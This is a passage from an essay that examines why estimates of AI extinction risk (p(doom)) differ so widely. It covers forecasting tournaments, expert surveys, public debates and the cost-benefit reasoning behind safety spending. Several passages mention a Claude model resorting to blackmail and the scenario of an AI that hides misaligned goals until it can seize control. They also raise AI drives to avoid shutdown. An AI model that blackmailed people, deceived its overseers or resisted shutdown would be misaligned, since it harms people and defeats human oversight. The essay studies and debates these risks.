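| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. If the true chance is about 22%, the expected gap between them once the answer is known is 21.7 points, so the best question in the project would remove about one point, or 5%, of their disagreement.

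The gap between Blake and Yael will shrink only if METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael becomes less worried as a result. If METR does find them, the two will disagree more. Other skeptics would respond more strongly than Blake, and the median skeptic's p(doom) would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic also saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

The organizers never asked how people would respond to several answers at once, so all the questions together might explain much more than 5% of the gap. But someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect it to change much, because if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

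One of the questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The answer is almost certainly yes, because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, the median skeptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved one of the listed problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant put it at 20% if AI did and 24% if it didn't. By these forecasts, an event that both groups thought unlikely should hardly affect their disagreement.

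For both groups, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and for concerned participants, whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect their own estimate at all.

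Rosenberg and colleagues think people would treat such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence. That is reasonable, since someone whose judgment you trust may notice things you missed. But if each group trusts only its own members to judge the evidence, neither has much reason to follow when the other changes its mind.

The participants often disagreed about what an event would imply about the risk. For example, ten of the 22 participants said they would raise their estimate of the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said they would lower it and four said they would not change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Participants disagreed within the skeptic and worrier groups, not just between them.

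All these conditional forecasts are fragile. In one question, concerned participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters happened, the second deadlier or more costly than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, below their original estimate. They had also expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, but when their estimates did change, some gave attention from policymakers as one of the main reasons.

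### Different expectations about how the world works

Despite their different estimates of extinction risk, both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median skeptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450.

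The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, so the groups may still have disagreed about extinction itself. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100, whereas the skeptics spread their 30% over the whole period. Part of the disagreement about p(doom) by 2100 is therefore about how soon a very bad outcome would happen.

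Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted untested theories. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humans could live safely alongside something smarter than they are.

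These may not be general outlooks. A commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that the group relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history, while a skeptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened. A third replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That failure is some evidence against the concerned group's case, though it is weaker evidence because the superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

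A very different study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), also found that people disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause. It used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both thought extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

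The language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions they analyzed across all topics, so some details may be wrong. But if the overall finding is right, more information about today's models won't bring LeCun and Yampolskiy much closer to agreement unless it also bears on what happens next.

### An hour at Harvard

People without settled views are easier to persuade. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions.

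Among the 89 people who answered Kestin and Soares's survey before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The two groups started with similar estimates, so the event left newcomers more worried than experts.

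The audience was self-selected and already worried, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with Soares, who had just spoken to them. Soares also co-wrote the report of the results. Nobody surveyed the audience later, and there was no comparison group that heard a skeptic instead.

Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their answers, which they take as a sign that the changes in belief were real. That may well be right, but an equally persuasive talk by LeCun might have made the same newcomers more confident in a lower estimate. If newcomers tend to move toward whichever speaker they hear, public debate could push different audiences further apart.

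### Can more evidence ever settle it?

A more radical argument is that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't settle p(doom) from the evidence available before a catastrophe. In this argument, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to about the same number given the same evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because observations of its orbit soon outweigh whatever people believed beforehand. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is non-canonical if rival frameworks predict the same observations until it happens.

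Suppose one hypothesis is that advanced AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to seize control, and another is that companies and governments will correct dangerous systems as they appear. Both might predict the same next ten years, with more capable models, some accidents and no catastrophe. If both assign the same probability to every observation, each likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of data will change anyone's odds between the two.

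The estimate then depends entirely on the prior. A perfect reasoner might favor simple theories, for instance by halving a theory's prior for every extra bit of code needed to describe it. But a theory that is short in one programming language can be long in another, and a framework is a bit like a language. If the doom story is 10 bits shorter than the safety story in one framework, the prior odds of doom are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If the doom story is 10 bits longer in another framework, the probability is about 0.1%. The length of a program that translates between the frameworks limits how far apart the two priors can be, but for whole worldviews that limit may be too loose to be useful.

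Some evidence does distinguish between frameworks, but it may move the estimates of people who hold them in opposite directions, as the question about economic growth did for FRI's participants. If new evidence widens the gap about as often as it narrows it, the gap will fluctuate instead of steadily closing.

Another part of the argument is that if "doom" means humanity permanently loses its potential, nobody can ever confirm that it has happened, because people might recover later. This is a problem for broad definitions, but not if doom means the death of all humans by 2100, which either will or won't have happened by then.

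The natural reply is that a probability can be knowable even if the event has no precedent. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could see a moon-sized rock approaching and use physics to predict what it would do. For AI, there is plenty of ordinary evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which are what people argue about when they debate p(doom). A patient enough reasoner should therefore be able to find out whose view of the world is wrong.

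Defenders of the non-canonical view can answer that the astronomers already agree about gravity, while people debating AI disagree about the mechanism. A large amount of data doesn't help if rival frameworks explain all of it equally well.

People's theories about AI make different predictions, so the mathematical point that data can't choose between theories with identical predictions doesn't apply to them. In FRI's project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR would report those abilities by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Such a report would favor the concerned group's view of AI by 25 to 1, while its absence would favor the skeptics' view by about 1.3 to 1. Observations can also inform Soares and Carlsmith's dispute about whether dangerous abilities will arrive suddenly or gradually.

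People can be wrong on one of these tests and keep their p(doom). A skeptic can accept that AI is more capable than expected and still think that people will control it. Similarly, the XPT's superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction than the experts even when they assumed rapid progress. For now, p(doom) is non-canonical in practice, since reasonable people with the same evidence reach very different numbers, though nobody has shown that it must stay that way.

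Rival camps could make progress by agreeing in advance on what a test result would mean, including whether it should raise or lower the estimate, but such agreement is hard to reach. Even on the METR question, the best one FRI found, some concerned participants said they would be *less* worried if evaluators discovered the dangerous abilities, because it would mean the evaluations were working.

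## Whether the estimates are ideological

When people's estimates barely change after months of argument, outsiders suspect that the estimates were never based much on arguments. Critics have called p(doom) a prejudice, a creed and a sales pitch, and each charge needs its own evidence.

| Charge | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior:** the figure mostly restates what someone believed before looking at evidence about AI | People keep their estimates when they learn something new | Estimates move a lot, in the direction people said they would |
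| **Community:** the starting belief comes from a group or a general worldview | Someone's friends or outlook predict their estimate, and they change their mind when the group does | Outsiders reach similar estimates on their own |
| **Motive:** people state the figure for money, status or influence | Estimates rise with what the speaker stands to gain | People say the same thing at a cost to themselves, or before there was anything to gain |

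An estimate can depend on a prior without being shaped by a community, as with a hermit who has always expected machines to destroy the world. It can also have a motive behind it without a belief system, as when a salesman privately puts the risk at zero but publicly says 20%.

### How much of the number is prior

A stated p(doom) doesn't show how much of it comes from a person's prior and how much from evidence. Suppose two people both say 20%. One started at 1% and then found evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 25. The other started at 15% and needed a ratio of only 1.4. The first person has learned a great deal, or thinks she has, while the second person's estimate comes mostly from the prior.

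People rarely report both parts, so the best available test is how they respond to new evidence and arguments. FRI's eight-week debate barely moved either side. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen contrasts this kind of result with the history of relativity. As a teenager, he found it absurd that time passes more slowly for a moving clock, but he had to accept it because of the facts, as physicists before him had. In discussions of AI risk, he sees people change their minds about small things but hardly ever about big ones. Nielsen takes the risk very seriously himself, but he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is extremely hard, and that keeping one's initial view is often sensible.

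Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating people's jobs, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The book predicts that AI trained with roughly today's methods will have goals very unlike ours. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about today's methods should make predictions about today's systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about what it wants, since its developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that by this reasoning a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it can't be tested and reasons at length about beings nobody has observed.

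This is a good criticism of an estimate above 95%. If current AI systems provide little evidence either way, that much confidence needs another basis, and the book bases it largely on an analogy with evolution. Barnett and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the absence of murderous plots among today's AI systems as evidence against the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect few plots for now. They expect an AI with the wrong goals to behave well until it is strong enough to win.

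Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of "alien drives" include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviors, and that models rarely behave this way. The first point is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a very powerful AI with Hitler's drives would still be worrying.

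Their own optimism also depends on a prior. They expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, because developers will find problems and fix them. Between a harmless AI and one that could conquer the world, they expect a long middle period with systems rather like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't wipe out humanity. They have some evidence for this, since language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether the middle period will be long enough, and the record of today's models doesn't settle that question.

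The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns our bodies into paper clips. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If Pinker is right, an AI couldn't design a perfect weapon by reasoning alone, which is a reason for a lower p(doom).

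Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that since 2019 Pinker has expected AI progress to stall. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander also points out that mental abilities tend to be correlated. Psychologists have found this in people, other primates and rats, and the AI models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets.

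Pinker's record is a reason to distrust his sense of what is preposterous, but it doesn't refute his point about experiments. A model that can solve famous equations may still need a laboratory to design a virus. Alexander's better record on AI progress doesn't show that he is right about extinction, either. Recht (2026) points out in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that someone can predict a system well without understanding it.

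In a later essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinction at between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison makes Alexander's figure sound absurd only to readers who already think extinction is much less likely than a Rubio nomination. It also sets an estimate with no deadline beside one that voters will settle within two years.

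The charge that these estimates mostly reflect people's priors is largely right, and it applies to LeCun's 0.01% as much as to Yudkowsky's 99.5%. No evidence about AI so far has a likelihood ratio nearly large enough to explain the gap between them. But a prior can be based on real knowledge rather than prejudice, such as knowledge of how other technologies became safer or what happened to the Neanderthals. People disagree about which knowledge applies to AI, and nobody has found a way to check who is right.

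### Who is worried, and what they have read

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is one of the few attempts to find out where people get the priors that so strongly influence their estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had been through the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey.

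Field asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
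| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected future systems to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

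Views about policy correlated with the bundles. Respondents who wanted human-beating AI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated the statement 1.8. This correlation doesn't show that the answers are ideological, even though whether people could switch off an advanced AI is a technical question. People without any ideology would show the same pattern, because someone who concludes that nobody could switch off such an AI has an excellent reason not to want one.

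Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another was scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

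Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But his results would look the same if people who were already worried had gone on to read that literature. Similarly, members of the public who can define transubstantiation are probably more likely than others to be Catholic, but that is little evidence about whether the doctrine is true.

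The choice of terms makes this problem worse, because people worried about AI coined several of them. Field's hardest item, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept is too vague to have predicted much, and that people in effective altruism and AI safety have absorbed it anyway. If so, knowing the term may reflect time spent in those communities rather than expertise. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could reverse Field's argument and attribute their worry to ignorance.

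The correlation is also weak. At −0.23, it means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of it could come from the safety researchers alone, a group of no more than about ten people who knew the terms and mostly rejected the statement.

One part of the survey could help separate cause from effect. Field gave each person one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention extinction. If learning the arguments makes people worried, those who read the warnings should have become more worried than the others. They did, slightly, but the differences weren't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics just need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people got that far in the survey and five minutes of reading is very different from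 years of study.

### People who worry about everything

XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war. We wouldn't expect this if their AI estimates depended only on what they knew about AI. It suggests that something more general also affects their estimates, and a gloomy outlook is the obvious candidate.

Other things besides temperament could lead someone to give high estimates for many risks. Someone who rounds every small risk up to 1% will look worried about all of them. The risks may also be connected, since AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen, and a world that is bad at controlling nuclear weapons may be bad at controlling AI. A person who believes these things should give high estimates for all of them, whatever her temperament.

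Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, has no doubt about the explanation. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, describes the worried people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "millenarian death cult" that has discovered computers. Anxious groups have always predicted the apocalypse, he writes, but charts and simulations now give their predictions an "illusory objectivity". His precedent is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. A computer model called World3 later backed similar fears with graphs of exponential growth. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which she thinks sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data. (She gives his deadline as 2030, though he said "within the next decade".)

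Ehrlich was wrong, and his case shows that a group can use mathematics to make its fears look well-founded. But Recht's other example is climate activism, which he says uses similar language but views with more sympathy. Climate models draw on centuries of evidence. If committed activists with frightening curves can raise both false and well-supported alarms, we have to examine what went into the curves to tell which kind the AI alarm is.

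The community charge has a useful consequence even if it is only partly true, which is that counting heads overstates the evidence. Suppose 100 people estimate a risk, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 because they have read the same books and talk to the same friends. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

If 1,000 such people answer, the number rises only to 5.0. The same reduction applies to skeptics who all rely on the history of failed prophecies.

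Some members of the community have worried about this too. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asked fellow users of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and things felt much as they did in June 2025. Valentine compared talk about AI risk to an audio illusion in which a tone seems to rise forever but is really looping. The proposal is good because it names a date and commits people before they know the result, but Valentine admits that its condition is hard to define. AI has already changed so much since June 2025 that most readers could reasonably say the condition no longer applies.

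### What changed Hinton's and Gowers's minds

Hinton's change of mind suggests that p(doom) doesn't depend only on membership in the community, because he came to share its fears without joining it first. He had spent decades trying to make neural networks work and was 75 when he left Google in 2023. He explained at the time that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, and that he no longer thought so. Recent language models had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because many copies of one model can each learn something different and then share all of it.

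These reasons are about AI, and anyone can dispute them. They bear mainly on how soon AI will overtake us, and much less on whether it will then kill us. Hinton seems aware of this. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called a 10% chance "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

The mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers gives a much fuller account of being partway through changing his mind in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He recalls a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording was never released, and Gowers thinks this was probably because he raised only the first objections that occur to people, which Yudkowsky had heard many times. He now calls these "layer-1"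 arguments and believes that anyone who relies on them needs an answer to the standard replies.

Several things influenced Gowers. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately turned to AI safety, invited him onto the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried to be and decided he should find out. Another mathematician gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner, and he finished it within 24 hours. He also read about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and found parts of it disturbing.

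This story gives some support to the community charge, since colleagues Gowers respected led him to the subject and one of them gave him the book. But they only got him to look at the arguments, which he then compared with his own, and he found his own inadequate. He also hasn't adopted the group's numbers, and says he is far too uncertain to urge any particular position on his readers.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided the question because he was afraid of what he would owe his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. Years earlier he had declined to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason, having heard that it turned people into vegetarians. The wish to carry on with an ordinary life pushes estimates down, and it probably affects many more people than the motives critics usually look for, such as fame or funding,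 which push estimates up.

Two famous converts can't show how often this happens, because newspapers report it when a Nobel laureate becomes frightened but seldom when somebody stops worrying. In AI Impacts' broader survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Unless worried researchers were much more likely to respond, that is far too many people to all belong to one Bay Area subculture. Belonging to that subculture doesn't guarantee a high estimate either. The founders of Mechanize, for example, all came from Epoch AI, a research group with close ties to the safety community.

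The charge that these estimates reflect a person's community is partly right. Community strongly affects which arguments people hear, which ones they take seriously and whose change of mind would impress them. But it doesn't explain well why thousands of researchers outside the community are worried, and the surveys don't show how often joining a group makes people worried rather than attracting people who already were.

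### Money, attention and status

People sometimes make forecasts for reasons other than predicting the future, and Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among them. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, made his name by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. A court astrologer to Louis XI of France supposedly saved himself from execution by predicting that he would die three days before the king.

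In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks that AI companies have persuaded the public that super-smart men are creating something beyond ordinary understanding. When those men say it might kill everyone, he thinks, interviewers are too stunned to ask how they know. Ball wants people to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. But he also writes that the companies now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they aren't lying, and his complaint is mostly about who gets to speak.

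According to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the technology critic Paris Marx takes a blunter view, regarding the apocalypse as a science-fiction story that advertises the companies' products and draws attention away from ordinary harms. Wennerberg disagrees and presumes that the researchers mean what they say, though he thinks they say it badly. He compares Hubinger's tone to that of someone mentioning that a lot of his colleagues play *Magic: The Gathering*. A professional publicist probably wouldn't have approved a post written in that tone.

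Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers it clearly false that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to bring about regulations that shut out smaller rivals. Many experts who don't work for AI companies are worried. Others were willing to lose money to speak, including Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.

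The 2013 record predates Amodei's company, so it is good evidence that he didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. It also supports the charge that such fears come from a particular community, because it is a transcript of a long discussion with Yudkowsky and other people in AI safety. Amodei developed his fears in the circle that coined the term p(doom).

Giving up $2 million shows that Kokotajlo is sincere, but not that he is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) separates sincerity from accuracy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but defends Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and values Coxon's post as testimony about what people inside the companies think.

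In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). They should have agreed less if working in the industry gave people a reason to exaggerate the danger. This is some evidence against a general industry bias, though the survey had fewer than 20 industry respondents. It doesn't rule out bias at a particular company, because most engineers have less to gain from publicity than a chief executive does.

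The charge that motives bias the estimates is strongest if it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Companies choose whom to hire and whose warnings to publicize. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0% probably won't apply to work on alignment at Anthropic, and someone who puts it at 99% probably won't want to work there at all. The estimates that come out of the company may all be sincere and still not represent what researchers in general believe.

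Recht suspects that the forecasts serve as plans. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, ends in one version with AI exterminating humanity. Recht says that such scenarios draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and calls them "design documents, not forecasts". If he is right that companies with trillions of dollars are working toward these systems, the companies are more likely to build them, which should raise p(doom). He also says that the companies want a machine god that will either kill us or keep us as pets, but he quotes nobody who wants AI to kill us.

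People with low estimates have financial interests too. Andreessen invests in AI, Mechanize sells to the companies that build it, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his shares has to dismiss them as well. That would leave mostly academics in the debate, and many of them are worried.

So ulterior motives mostly don't explain why people believe in the risk. They may explain some of the publicity, and Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, thinks p(doom) is mainly useful for marketing. When a respected person announces a high or low number, others ask why. Anonymous survey respondents get no such attention, yet their median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was still 5%.

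Proving that people have a motive to warn about AI would not show that AI is safe. Suppose a reader is certain that Anthropic's staff would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. The warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave her estimate unchanged, whether it was 0.1% or 30%. Ball's title says that we won't die from AI, but to support that claim he would need an argument about AI as well as one about the people who build it. Pinker accepts this distinction in his letter to Alexander, where he writes that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He also writes that bets should be about predictions that people can verify.

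## What a decision needs from the number

A government can't wait for people to agree on p(doom) before deciding what to do about AI, but it may not need them to agree. Many decisions depend only on whether the probability is above or below some threshold.

### Where a safety measure breaks even

People usually find the threshold by comparing expected values. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10, so it is worth buying for $5 but not for $20.

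Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and p is the probability of catastrophe without it. The measure then lowers the probability by p/10. If it costs 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth buying when

p / 10 > 0.1%, or p > 1%

If the measure costs only 0.01%, the threshold falls to 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the share of the risk that the measure removes.

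The table applies this to the estimates from LeCun (0.01%), the XPT's median superforecaster (0.38%) and median AI expert (3%), Hinton (10% to 20%) and Yudkowsky (99.5%). The comparison assumes they all refer to the same catastrophe, although they cover different outcomes and dates.

| Cost, as a share of what catastrophe would destroy | Share of the risk removed | Worth buying if p is above | Who should buy it |
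|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | A tenth | 0.1% | Everyone except LeCun |
| 0.1% | A tenth | 1% | The AI expert, Hinton and Yudkowsky |
| 10% | Half | 20% | Only Yudkowsky |

The superforecaster's and Yudkowsky's estimates differ by a factor of about 260, but both lead to the same decision on the cheapest measure. The decision on the second measure depends on whether the superforecaster or the AI expert is right, even though their estimates are much closer. The disagreement between Hinton and Yudkowsky matters only if someone proposes a very large sacrifice, such as giving up advanced AI altogether.

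The small percentages in the first column represent large expected losses. If we value each life at $1 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and 0.01% of that is $800 billion. An $8 billion research program that removed a tenth of the risk would break even at a p(doom) of 0.001%, so it would be worth funding even on LeCun's estimate. If it removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, it would break even at 1%, and it would not be worth funding on his estimate. A disagreement about how well a program works can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about p(doom).

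### What people would risk for the benefits

A measure that slows AI down also costs whatever wealth AI would have produced. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, choosing for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a number θ, the planner's aversion to risk. If C is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, and extinction counts as zero, then

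utility = ln(C) if θ = 1

utility = 1 − 1/C if θ = 2

In a simplified, one-time gamble (their own model runs over many years), people now live at ten times the minimum, and AI will either make them a thousand times richer or kill them all. With θ = 1, utility would rise from 2.3 to 9.2, so the planner should accept a risk of extinction as high as 75%. With θ = 2, utility is already 0.9 and can never exceed 1, so the planner should accept no more than about 10%. If two planners with these different values of θ both put p(doom) at 30%, only the first should take the gamble.

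Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of how individuals behave. With those values, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, even if the probability of catastrophe is low. They call such calculations uncharted territory, since nobody knows whether people's attitudes to ordinary spending show how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A planner could also be willing to pay for a lower risk even if nobody knew how to lower it.

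### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can give absurd advice when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun but talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet anyway. The mugger says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

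1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

Pascal hands over his wallet because it is worth only one happy day to him. Yudkowsky had named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any cost, but the mugger's offer is finite.

Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. If that is a trillion trillion people, a one in a trillion chance of extinction is as bad as a trillion deaths, and preventing it comes before everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Anyone can use it to demand almost any sacrifice, and no realistic evidence could make the probability small enough to justify refusing.

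The objection doesn't apply to someone who sincerely believes that p(doom) is 10%. Pascal's mistake is to let the size of the prize make up for a negligible chance of getting it, and 10% isn't negligible, as she would agree if it were the chance of a bridge collapsing. On her estimate, the expected death toll among people alive today is 800 million, so her concern doesn't depend on counting future generations. Even LeCun's 0.01% gives 800,000 expected deaths. Her 10% may be far too high, but her error would then be about AI.

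She may still face a version of the problem when she decides what to do herself. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that an everyday action has a minuscule chance of affecting the future of humanity. Most donations to AI safety also have only a tiny chance of making the difference. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on such risks is much like voting, which few people consider a mugging although one vote hardly ever decides an election. This reply works if the chance isn't too small. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an average of eight people now alive. At one in a quadrillion, the donor would need to count those trillions of future people to justify the money.

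### Can you decide without a probability?

So far we've assumed that there is a p to put into the formula. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can count how many similar buildings burned down. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few past cases are similar enough, and has to rely on what Knight calls an "estimate".

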